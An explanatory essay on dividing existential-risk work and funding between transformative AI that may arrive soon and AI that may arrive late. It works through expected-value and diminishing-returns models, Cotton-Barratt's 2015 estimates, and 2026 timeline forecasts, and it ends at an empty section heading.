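# Dividing existential risk work between risks that may arrive soon and risks that may arrive late

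## What the question is and the terms it uses

People who work on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, rarely know when the danger they are working on will arrive. The date affects what they should do, because work that would help against a danger three years away is often of little use against one thirty years away, and vice versa.

A funder with one grant to make can pay for safety research on present AI systems, usable within two years, or for a training programme that will produce competent researchers in ten. If AI powerful enough to threaten humanity arrives in five years, the programme will not yet have produced any researchers, while the safety research may help. If it arrives in twenty-five, the systems that the research studied will probably be obsolete, and the programme's graduates will have had fifteen years to work. The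 funder does not know when such AI will arrive, and waiting to find out would use up the time left to prepare.

Large funders face this question in practice. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), by its head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking. In 2025, Claire Zabel launched a team there to plan for powerful AI arriving within the next few years. According to Coefficient Giving's profile page *Claire Zabel*, the team finds and carries out initiatives that would be especially helpful in that case. The funder's other AI teams divide the field by theme and hedge across several possible arrival dates. The head of grantmaking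 also thinks most of the work is worth doing even if powerful AI arrives late. That may well be right, but work can be worth doing in both cases and still be far from the best choice in one of them.

### Existential risk and transformative AI

Defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone is too narrow. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) describes a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level, with civilisation never recovering, and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. People survive in both cases, but most of what made the future worth protecting is lost. The two best-known definitions therefore refer to potential. Nick Bostrom's covers both premature extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable future development.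 Toby Ord's is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction.

"Potential" is hard to define, as Greaves shows with the example of a world dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling. If potential means the best future that remains possible, the dictatorship has destroyed none of it, which cannot be right. She prefers to measure the loss in expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. For dividing work over time, it is enough to define existential catastrophe loosely as extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Permanence matters most here because people cannot repair the damage afterwards, so anything that is going to help must be ready before the risk arrives.

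The main case is transformative AI, meaning AI able to change civilisation as a whole, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. This threshold is vague, and people will probably argue about whether the world has crossed it. The date of crossing it is still more useful for planning than the date of a more precise milestone on a test, because it is roughly when a plan must have worked.

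### From the timing of work to the timing of the risk

The question began as one about when to work on existential risk. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Toby Ord asked when in the coming decades a given amount of work does the most good, and found that it depends on the kind of work. Object-level work addresses a risk directly, for example by developing a method for making an AI system safe. Meta-level work increases the amount of later work or directs it better, and includes recruitment, training, fundraising and choosing which risk to study. Ord wanted more meta-level work over the following decade and more object-level work after that, chiefly because distant dangers are hard to see clearly and people can easily work on the wrong thing.

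In 2014, most of the risk from AI appeared to be about 25 to 35 years away. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers.

In practice, grants mix direct work with capacity-building. Open Philanthropy says in its call for proposals, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, that the programme is not primarily for direct work, but that it expects many grants to include both. The distinction also doesn't match neatly with the one between early and late risks, because capacity-building such as a recruitment drive can produce results within a year, while direct work such as basic mathematics may take thirty.

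Ord's plan relied on a middle estimate of the date. A year later, his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) addressed the uncertainty around that estimate in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He considered two scenarios. In the soon scenario, people first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within twenty years, by 2035. In the late scenario, they first have to do so in the fifty years after that. He left out the case in which no such AI comes within seventy years, since present work probably matters less there. Soon work is chosen because it helps in the soon scenario, and late work because it helps in the late one.

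Cotton-Barratt put the cut-off between soon and late where he thought sensible strategies start to differ, and he called the choice somewhat arbitrary. Moving it does not change the form of the analysis, and people have moved it a good deal. Cotton-Barratt's soon scenario covered two decades, while Zabel's team plans for the next few years. A claim that work on soon risks deserves more money therefore means little without a cut-off date.

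Cotton-Barratt announced the report in the post *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, where a reader asked what soon work looks like. Cotton-Barratt suggested studies of the AI architectures most likely to succeed, design work on containment, and high-quality data sets of human values, in case it proves easy for AI to learn values from them. He granted that all of these might turn out to be useless. The discussion also covered the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that then had money from Elon Musk to give out, and the difficulty of applying a target ratio of soon to late funding without being able to tell which proposals are which. Proposals that assume present systems or need ten years to produce results are easy to classify, but many others are not.

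The difference between work on soon and late risks also exists outside AI. The topic page *Timing of existential risk mitigation* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, uses climate change as an example. If climate change does great harm within a decade, the likely cause is an unforeseen feedback effect, while gradual warming from industrial emissions matters more later. Preparing for a sudden feedback effect takes different work from preparing for gradual warming.

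### What one more unit of work is worth

A funder deciding on a grant needs to know its marginal value, which is the good done by one more unit of work, given all the other work that will be done before the deadline. Work on an enormously important problem may still have small marginal value if thousands of people will work on it anyway.

Marginal value usually falls as the total grows, which economists call diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt expects this here because nobody knows how hard these problems are, and reasonable guesses span several orders of magnitude. Suppose a problem might take anywhere from ten to ten thousand researcher-years, and each tenfold range in between is equally likely to contain the true figure. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 then covers as many of the possible difficulties as going from 100 to 1,000, but takes a tenth of the work.

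This gives logarithmic returns, in which each doubling of total work adds the same amount to the chance of success. If a doubling adds five percentage points, one more researcher-year adds about 0.07 of a point on top of 100 researcher-years and about 0.007 on top of 1,000. The arguments for soon work depend heavily on this assumption, and Cotton-Barratt warns that returns that diminish at a different rate could change his results substantially.

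### How much of each, and whether to separate them

Since soon and late work differ, Cotton-Barratt suggests, there may be reason to have "a portfolio of separate efforts". A portfolio in this sense is a set of efforts, each with its own scenario. He contrasts it with forgetting about one of the scenarios, and with looking for a single strategy, one line of work meant to do well in both. (Ord had also written of a "portfolio of labour", but he meant kinds of work spread over the years.)

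The twelve-page report raises that as a possibility in one sentence and does not argue for it at any length. Its later models compare an extra unit of soon work with an extra unit of late work. They assume from the start that the two are separate problems, so they cannot show that separating them was a good idea. The EA Forum page also argues only briefly that, because the right work differs by time-frame, a balanced portfolio must allocate resources among the time-frames.

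This topic raises two questions. The first is how much soon work and late work are each worth, and the second is whether they should be separate work at all. An invented example helps distinguish the two. A funder has ten equal grants, and nobody else is working on the problem. She thinks the soon scenario has a 30% chance and the late one 70%. Each grant helps in only one scenario. The first grant aimed at a scenario adds one percentage point to the chance of getting through it safely, the second adds half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on.

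| Division of the ten grants | Gain if AI comes soon | Gain if AI comes late | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten late | 0 | 2.93 points | 2.05 points |
| Five soon, five late | 2.28 points | 2.28 points | 2.28 points |
| Three soon, seven late | 1.83 points | 2.59 points | 2.37 points |

If soon grants and late grants are the only options, the best division is three soon grants and seven late ones. An eighth late grant would add an expected 0.09 of a point, less than the 0.10 that the third soon grant adds.

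Now suppose the funder finds an all-purpose project, and each grant to it has 90% of the effect of a specialised grant whichever scenario happens. Ten such grants add 2.64 points, so the single strategy is better than the best portfolio. If each grant has only 70% of the effect, ten grants add 2.05 points and the portfolio is better. The probabilities and the rate of diminishing returns are the same in both cases. The better choice depends on how much usefulness work loses when it has to serve two scenarios, which a comparison of soon work with late work does not measure.

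### Why this is not an investor's portfolio

The word "portfolio" comes from finance, but the investor's reason for diversifying does not apply here. An investor holds many assets because their gains and losses partly cancel. She gives up some expected return for less variance, meaning results that scatter less around their average. This makes sense for her because losing half her savings would hurt more than gaining the same amount would please.

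Work to reduce existential risk aims to raise the probability that humanity survives. A 50% chance of raising that probability by one percentage point is worth as much as a certain rise of half a point, so certainty adds no value when the expected gain is the same.

The difference is easier to see without diminishing returns, when every grant adds a full point in its scenario. Aiming all ten grants at the late scenario then has an expected gain of 7 points, but achieves nothing if AI comes soon. Splitting them five and five gains 5 points in either scenario, with no variance. An investor might well choose the even split, but a funder who wants the best chance of survival should put all ten grants into the late scenario. In the original example, she spread her grants only because the eighth late grant did less good than the third soon one.

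The five-and-five division also appeals to anyone who fears regretting a bad bet, because it keeps the largest possible regret small. The page for the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (July 2026) lists "choosing a plan that minimises regret rather than maximises impact" as a mistake. In the example with constant returns, that mistake loses two points out of seven.

In finance, a hedge is a purchase that offsets a possible loss. Here, hedging means giving a scenario more effort than its probability alone would warrant, and the reason to do so is again expected value. Suppose other people will pay for ten late grants whatever the funder does. Her first late grant is then the eleventh overall, and it adds little because of the diminishing returns shown in the table. Her best division becomes six soon grants and four late ones, although the soon scenario is still only 30%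 likely. Counting everyone's money, that makes six soon grants and fourteen late ones, the same three-to-seven division as before.

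## Dividing the future into scenarios and estimating their probabilities

The funder in the earlier example gave the soon scenario a 30% chance and the late one 70%, and the best division of her grants followed from those probabilities. To estimate them, she first had to choose an event to forecast and a date that separates soon from late.

### Choosing the event

Forecasters who seem to disagree about when AI will arrive are often forecasting different things. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists half a dozen events they could mean, including AI taking over AI research without human involvement, humans losing the ability to change the outcome, and everyone dying.

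The right event to forecast when dividing work is the one after which the work can no longer help. Ord chose transformative AI for this reason in *Broad Timelines* (2026). AI that meets his definition would double the rate of progress, and it could take over the world if it were misaligned, meaning it had goals its makers did not intend. In the July interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he called the arrival of transformative AI the deadline for alignment.

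Elsewhere in the essay Ord offers three markers of the threshold: AI that could take over, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. Readers objected that these could come years apart. One thought AI might well put half of humanity out of work some years before it could take over. Another answered that AI able to do that would also speed up AI research so much that the ability to take over would soon follow. Readers also objected that nobody knows how to test whether an AI could take over.

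Ord replied that he knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. If he forecast the date when AI can do 99% of remote jobs, he would still have to work out how that date relates to the deadline for alignment. Forecasters would also spend their effort on the last 1% of jobs, some of which may stay with humans for legal or personal reasons.

This answers the complaint about vagueness better than the one about gaps. Ord thinks the gaps could be long. He said in July that a superintelligent system in a data centre might need anything from six months to twenty years to become competent at a senior level, depending on the job. A funder can partly avoid the problem by choosing, for each project, the event after which it would stop being much use. Research meant for human engineers at AI companies loses most of its use once AI has replaced the engineers, while a treaty can help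 until governments lose the ability to enforce it. She still needs to define her scenarios by a single event for the whole portfolio, or their probabilities will not sum to one. Transformative AI in Ord's sense is a reasonable choice, provided she remembers that some of her projects have earlier deadlines.

### Choosing the cut-off

Cotton-Barratt's rule was to put the cut-off where sensible strategies start to differ. In Ord's example, some experts expect a volcano near a town to erupt within a year, and others expect it to erupt in ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan for an early eruption. If the earthworks would take four years to build, the rule puts the cut-off at four years rather than rounding it to five.

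A funder working on AI can list the projects she would support in each case and look for the arrival date at which her ranking changes. In the earlier choice between safety research and a ten-year training programme, she may judge that the programme becomes more valuable than the research only after its graduates have worked for two years, so her cut-off is twelve years away. For someone deciding whether to court the present US administration or build relationships with both parties, the cut-off is January 2029, when the presidential term ends. Ord's example is a European alternative to American AI projects, which is pointless if AI is two years away but could be the most important project of all if AI is ten years away.

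How likely the soon scenario looks also depends on the cut-off. Ord worked through a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. As of March 2026, the forecast gave a 28% chance of AI matching top human experts during the current presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later still. The soon scenario therefore has a probability of 28% if the cut-off is the end of the current term, 63% if it is one term later, and 76% if it is two terms later. Two people who accept the same forecast can disagree about whether AI will come "soon" because they use different cut-offs.

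The funder can use more than two scenarios. If she would act differently for arrival within two years, in five years and in twenty, she should have three. Another scenario that wouldn't change what she does only adds work.

### Using absolute probabilities

Each scenario then needs an absolute probability, which is the chance, as seen from today, that people will face the risk in that period. It is easy to use a conditional probability by mistake.

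Suppose there is a 30% chance that transformative AI arrives before the cut-off, and a 2% chance that a pandemic or nuclear war destroys civilisation by then, before AI arrives. That leaves a 68% chance that civilisation reaches the cut-off without transformative AI. If AI then has a 90% chance of arriving later while people are still alive, the absolute probability of the late scenario is 0.68 × 0.9, or about 61%. A funder who used 90% instead of 61% would give late work about 1.5 times the weight it should have.

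The 61% already allows for the possibility that an earlier catastrophe leaves nobody to benefit from late work, so discounting late work again for that reason would count the same catastrophe twice.

### Keeping the whole distribution

A median date is not enough for this calculation. Two forecasters may both have a median of 2038 while one puts a 20% probability on the next five years and the other puts 2%. With a five-year cut-off, work on risks that may arrive soon gets ten times as much weight under the first forecast as under the second.

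A single date would leave out most of the information in Kokotajlo's March forecast. He considered 2028 the most likely year, but gave the event only a 27% chance of happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which excludes the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker concluding from this that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks that is a better summary than "four years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five.

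Planning for the most likely period has the same fault. In that forecast, the next presidential term was the most likely period but had only a 35% chance, so a plan based on it alone would have ignored the other 65% of the probability.

As a shortcut, Delaney's *What timelines to act on* suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's timeline forecast, which is early 2029 on Kokotajlo's March figures. Delaney calls this very simplistic and agrees that in theory one should weight the impact at every date by its likelihood. He leans early because he thinks effort has somewhat more leverage if AI comes soon. Probability and leverage are easier to check when estimated separately, as Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) does.

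### Why Ord's distribution is so broad

Ord's own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He assigns a probability of about one in five to the next five years. He justifies such a broad distribution mainly by citing disagreement among experts.

Well-informed people give very different dates for advanced AI. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord argues that a person who holds a narrow range despite this disagreement must think it very unlikely that her equals see things more clearly than she does, although that should be true about half the time. The experts also come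 from different fields, and no person is in a good position to judge all their evidence.

He adds that most individual forecasters are very uncertain. Epoch AI collected leading estimates in 2023, and every one had an 80% interval at least fifty years wide. In surveys of thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, the combined forecasts had intervals running from years to centuries. The expected wait shrank by about 30% between the two surveys.

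Part of the spread comes from people forecasting different events, as Ord admits, so it overstates their disagreement about the world. Much of his evidence also dates from 2023. His argument is still strong enough to rule out planning for only one narrow window, but it does not settle whether a funder should give the next five years a probability of 10% or 40%, and her division depends on that number. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Ord that deferring to other experts does widen his own distribution and push his median a little later, but also raises his probability of very early arrival, so it makes little difference to what he would do.

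A funder can average several experts' probabilities for each scenario, weighted by how much she trusts each expert. If she gives one-third of the weight to a forecaster who puts 50% on the soon scenario and two-thirds to others who put 5% on it, her own probability is 20%. She can then have good reason to fund work on risks that may arrive soon, even if she thinks the forecaster who gave 50% is probably wrong.

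### The forecasts at the end of 2026

In his reply to Ord, Greenblatt put the probability that AI research and development will be fully automated at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. That fits with Redwood Research's April 2026 post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, in which he raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected full automation around 2030 or 2031, and AI that beats all humans on the job around 2033.

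Greenblatt's dates for those two events are two or three years apart, but he expects the second to follow the first probably within a year. Both can be true. Suppose the first event is equally likely to come in 2028, 2029, 2030, 2034 or 2040, and the second follows one year later, except that it takes four years if the first comes in 2030. The typical gap is one year, but the median dates are 2030 and 2034, four years apart. A funder who adds a fixed number of years to a forecast of one event to get a forecast of another can easily go wrong.

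The largest recent change followed a report that METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, published on 5 November 2026. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's AI development was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models helped. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary.

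Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The group, which includes Kokotajlo, now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather do research with only its AI systems than with the world's best human team and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That level of ability is close to the one in Kokotajlo's March forecast.

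The new forecasts depend heavily on METR's estimate, which is rough. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. Zvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely and that some people are overreacting. The most direct contrary evidence is in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. The length of real task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's benchmark implied. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because Anthropic had not released comparably detailed data, so he and METR may both be right about the companies they studied.

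Late arrival also remains possible. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) shortened his forecast by about a year in July and called fully automated AI research plausible by 2028, but he still saw a very real chance of a slower course lasting until the mid-2030s. He argued that nobody knows how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself unaided, whether present methods can produce all of them, or whether training on checkable tasks such as coding helps much with messier ones. Even fully automated research might only double the pace of AI progress if a shortage of computing power held it back.

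| Forecast | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over and doubles the rate of progress | 20% within five years; median 2038 |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord read him in March 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 27% by 2028; median 2030 |
| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research, April 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | A bit below 30% by the end of 2028 |
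| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development |
| Erdil, as Ord cites him | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

In July, Ord repeated his median of 2038 and added that he could not rule out arrival within nine months. His median is the latest among the 2026 forecasters here, but he also set the most demanding threshold and spoke four months before METR's report.

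The November forecast assumes no slowdown, which matters for planning. If a funder accepts a 50% chance without a slowdown, but thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would delay the event past 2027, her overall probability is 40%.

### Revising the probabilities as time passes

Suppose a funder thinks transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving in the next five years, a 30% chance in the seven years after that, and a 50% chance of arriving later or never. This is close to Ord's distribution. If five years pass without transformative AI, she divides the remaining probabilities by 0.8 so that they add up to 100%. The chance of arrival in the seven-year period rises from 30% to 37.5%, and the chance of later arrival or none rises from 50% to 62.5%.

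Her median is now later than 2038, even though all that happened was something she had thought 80% likely. So a forecaster whose median keeps moving later may be revising correctly rather than making excuses.

She can use the same arithmetic to work out how much less to trust a forecaster. Suppose she got her 20% by giving equal weight to two forecasters, one who put 40% on the first five years and another who put 0% on them. After five uneventful years, her weight on the first forecaster should fall from 50% to 37.5%.

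Dividing by 0.8 is enough only if all she has learned is that the event has not happened. She can predict some later evidence, and should include it in her estimates from the start. Wiblin expects the AI industry to be using a huge fraction of the world's new chips by 2030, after which it cannot keep growing by taking chips from phones and games. Ord thinks that if greater scale has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, building it may take new conceptual breakthroughs. Both are reasons to assign less probability now to the years after 2030. If she has already done so, she should not lower those probabilities again in 2031 for the same reasons.

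Other evidence is unexpected and may arrive well before any window closes. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's model at that time gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the group inferred from METR's report three months later. A result so unlikely under the model is a reason to doubt the model itself, so rescaling its old probabilities would not have been enough.

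### When a publicised date passes

Eli Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he, Kokotajlo and their co-authors set their scenario in 2027 because that was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo's median moved later before they finished, but they kept the date, partly because changing a nearly final draft would have been a lot of work. Many news outlets then reported the scenario as a precise prediction.

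Ord writes in *Broad Timelines* that most people read a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining", though forecasters may hope they will read it as a median. If the year passes without the predicted event, people may dismiss the forecasters and everyone associated with them. Those who warned about AI would then lose influence in the late scenario, when there was still time to use it.

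Much of that loss would be undeserved. Suppose someone equally trusts two forecasters, one who gave a 27% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 and one who gave 5%. If nothing happens by then, their trust in the first should fall only from 50% to about 43%. A miss would justify a larger loss for the November forecasts. Trust in a forecaster who gave a 50% chance of arrival before 2028, against a rival's 5%, should fall from 50% to about 34% if 2027 passes without the event.

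A missed forecast is harder to judge when the forecaster's probability is unknown. Anthropic has predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt expected this prediction to be clearly falsified by mid-2027, and noted that Anthropic's statements leave its confidence unclear.

Scientists usually wait for strong evidence before they speak, but Ord thinks this is the wrong norm for early arrival dates because policymakers need the partial evidence that exists. He says he does not yet know the best way to present it. In the spring, he suggested telling them that leading forecasters cannot rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. If there is room for only one phrase, he prefers "we don't know" to a year.

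He worries about how a minister might interpret that phrase. A mayor whose experts give a nearby volcano a 20% chance of erupting next year cannot act as if it won't erupt, even though it probably won't.

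## Comparing one more unit of soon work and of late work

The value of a funder's next grant depends on how much other work will be done before AI arrives, as well as on the probabilities she gives the soon and late scenarios. If AI arrives late, people will have had many more years to work on making it safe, so her grant will make less difference. If it arrives soon, only people working now can have prepared for it. In his 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt built two models to weigh this advantage of soon work against the lower probability that it will be needed. His direct model assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much other people do later, while his growth model assumes that it attracts much more work.

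### The value of one more unit

Both models start from the same product. Let S stand for the safety problem that people face if AI comes soon, and L for the one they face if it comes late. The probability of having to face S is p(S), and m(S) is the chance that one more unit of work on S will solve it. The value of that unit is

v(S) = p(S) × m(S)

and the same holds for L. A unit can be a researcher-year or a sum of money, provided it is the same for both problems.

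Cotton-Barratt calculates only the ratio v(S)/v(L). Both values are in the same units, so he does not have to compare the value of a small reduction in existential risk with that of ordinary goods such as better health, which nobody has a good way to do. He assumes that averting a catastrophe is equally valuable in both scenarios.

The probabilities come from forecasts. The chance m is harder to estimate because nobody knows how difficult either problem is.

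### Why the chance falls as total work grows

Cotton-Barratt took his answer from a simple model of research. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, an essay for the Global Priorities Project, sets out the model in full. In this model, a problem has a fixed difficulty D. People solve the problem by putting in D units of work, and any less achieves nothing. Nobody knows D in advance, so the chance of success rises gradually as the total amount of work passes more of D's possible values.

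The model is for people who don't know even the order of magnitude of D. The essay's rough test is that no tenfold range, such as 100 to 1,000 researcher-years, should seem more than 30% likely to contain the answer. Someone that unsure can spread her probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between the lowest plausible difficulty, x, and the highest, y. Her chance of success after a total of z units is then the fraction of that range that z has covered, measured on a logarithmic scale:

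chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

The slope of this curve is the chance that one more unit makes the difference:

marginal chance = 1 / (z × ln(y/x))

For the earlier range of ten to ten thousand researcher-years, one more researcher-year adds 0.029 of a percentage point if the total is 500, and 0.0029 of a point if it is 5,000. (That range narrowly fails the 30% test, since each tenfold step holds a third of the probability, but the numbers are simple.)

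The even spread is never exactly right, although the essay estimates that over the central range it is seldom wrong by much more than a factor of two. The models depend only on the 1/z in the formula, which can hold even when the even spread doesn't. Past work that failed to solve the problem rules out the lowest difficulties, which raises the marginal chance by the same factor at every later total. Someone with no idea of the problem's scale would use a Pareto distribution instead, and the marginal chance would still be a constant divided by z. If the problem may be impossible, they would multiply the marginal chance by the probability that it isn't.

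AI safety is a field with many problems. Cotton-Barratt argues in an essay that such fields also have roughly logarithmic returns if the difficulties of their problems span several orders of magnitude and the harder problems are not systematically more valuable. Suppose a field has ten problems that take one unit of work each, ten that take 10 and ten that take 100. Researchers who start with the easiest problems finish the first group with 10 units of work, the second with another 100 and the third with another 1,000. Each group takes ten times as much work as the one before it but yields about the same benefit.

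If returns are logarithmic and resources grow exponentially, results should accumulate at a steady pace. Cotton-Barratt points out that new drug approvals in the United States have accumulated at a roughly steady pace while spending grew exponentially, though he grants that this may have other causes. Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries follow the same pattern. None of this evidence is about AI safety, where nobody has a comparable count of results.

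### The direct model

Let r(S) be all the useful work people will do on S before the deadline if AI comes soon, and r(L) all the useful work they will do on L if it comes late. With logarithmic returns, one more unit of work raises the chance of success by an amount proportional to 1/r.

Present work also suffers from nearsightedness. Its authors cannot foresee the conditions in which people will need it, so a unit done today is less useful than a unit done when AI is nearly here. Let n(S) and n(L) be the shares of usefulness that present work keeps. Then m(S) is proportional to n(S)/r(S), m(L) is proportional to n(L)/r(L), and

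v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The probability ratio usually favors late work. Nearsightedness should favor soon work, because the near future is easier to foresee. Total work should also favor soon work, because the late scenario leaves more time for research and probably a richer world to pay for it.

Suppose the soon scenario has a 20% probability and the late one 80%. People will do 500 researcher-years of work if AI comes soon and 5,000 if it comes late. Present work keeps half of its usefulness in the soon scenario and a third in the late one. The ratio of the value of one more unit of soon work to that of late work is then 0.25 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.75. With the range of difficulties above, one more researcher-year of soon work adds about 0.0029 percentage points to the overall chance of success, while one of late work adds about 0.0008.

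The full version of the model also includes the ratio between the ranges of plausible difficulty for the two problems. Cotton-Barratt left it out of the simple version because it has little effect on the answer. Even if one problem's difficulty spanned six orders of magnitude and the other's only three, the answer would change by a factor of two.

When the funder is unsure of r, the value of her work depends on the average of 1/r, not on the average of r. If the late scenario is equally likely to receive 1,000 or 10,000 researcher-years, the average total is 5,500, but the average of 1/r is the same as if the total were certain to be about 1,800. If she used 5,500, she would undervalue late work threefold because she would be neglecting the possibility that few other people will work on it.

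### The growth model

Cotton-Barratt particularly questioned the assumption that present work has no effect on later work. A good early paper may draw people into a field, and some of them will draw in others. The growth model goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that total work on each problem grows exponentially because of the work and attention the problem has already received.

Let h(S) be the work that people have done on S up to now. If h(S) is 100 researcher-years, one more raises the total by 1%, and the total then stays 1% higher for as long as the growth lasts. With growth of 20% a year, the total after ten years is about 620 researcher-years, of which the extra one has produced six. After thirty years it is about 24,000, of which the extra one has produced nearly 240. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success at either date. The deadline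 therefore drops out, the marginal chance is proportional to 1/h, and

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The comparison also leaves out nearsightedness, which is reasonable if most of the value comes from people who join later and can see the conditions more clearly.

A funder can estimate h from a field's current annual work. Cotton-Barratt shows in an essay on the value of extra research that if annual work has always grown at a constant rate, the total to date grows at that rate too. With growth of 20% a year, the total to date is six times the current year's work.

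The growth model also assumes that growth never levels off, and that work on S does not attract work on L, or vice versa. Cotton-Barratt calls his growth assumptions probably unrealistic and says they favour late work. He did not know whether the independence assumption favours soon work or late work.

### The estimates of 2015

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates for the models from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Eight of them estimated the ratio of the probabilities after a discussion. He also collected five estimates of each of the other ratios, made without discussion.

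| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to late: p(S)/p(L) | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Usefulness kept by present work, soon to late: n(S)/n(L) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work before the deadline, late to soon: r(L)/r(S) | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Past work, late to soon: h(L)/h(S) | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

A ratio of 0.22 means that the soon scenario has about an 18% chance if one of the two happens. Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone thought late arrival was much more likely, but at least one of his eight colleagues thought soon arrival was more likely.

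With the median values, the direct model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3, so an extra unit of soon work is about three times as valuable as one of late work. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so late work is about one and a half times as valuable as soon work. Cotton-Barratt chose models that err in opposite directions, and he expects the truth to lie somewhere between them.

A funder can choose a position between the two models by estimating a multiplier, which is the number of units of work that one unit will have grown into by the deadline, including the original unit. In the direct model every multiplier is 1. In the growth model it is r/h, and on the median estimates the multiplier for late work is about 3.3 times the one for soon work. That is just enough to cancel the advantage that soon work has in the direct model, so late work leads in the growth model only because that model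 leaves out nearsightedness. If the people whom late work attracts are as nearsighted as the people doing it now, one more unit of either kind of work is equally valuable.

### What Cotton-Barratt concluded

Cotton-Barratt's firmest conclusion was that neither soon work nor late work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other. The models compare typical work in each area, but individual projects differ from one another by more than a factor of three. If a typical soon project is 3.3 times as valuable as a typical late one, a late project that is five times as effective as usual is still a better grant than a typical soon one, so the ratio is not a reason to reject every late proposal.

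He also concluded that late work is useful mainly because it attracts attention and further work, and that people should design it for that purpose. If people have done 100 researcher-years of work on L so far and will have done 5,000 by the deadline, one unit done now becomes 50 under the growth model. If S also starts at 100 but will reach only 500, one unit of soon work becomes five. The growth model exaggerates both multipliers, but even if the true multiplier for L is much smaller than 50, the further work can still matter more than the original unit. For soon work, he found it less clear whether growth or direct usefulness matters more.

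Cotton-Barratt's recommendation to do more soon work was weaker. The models "weakly suggest" it, and he thought they showed a serious possibility that people were neglecting the soon scenario. He also had some support from outside the models. People like close, concrete problems, which might lead them to do too much soon work, but he guessed that the fear of looking foolish was a stronger influence and kept them away from it. If someone spends twenty years preparing for an event that seems to have a 1% chance, and it doesn't happen, they will usually look back and see that the chance was even lower.

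Finally, he wanted people to put more effort into estimating the ratios. The individual answers differed so much that swapping one researcher's estimates for another's could turn a clear preference for soon work into a clear preference for late work.

### How far the results can move

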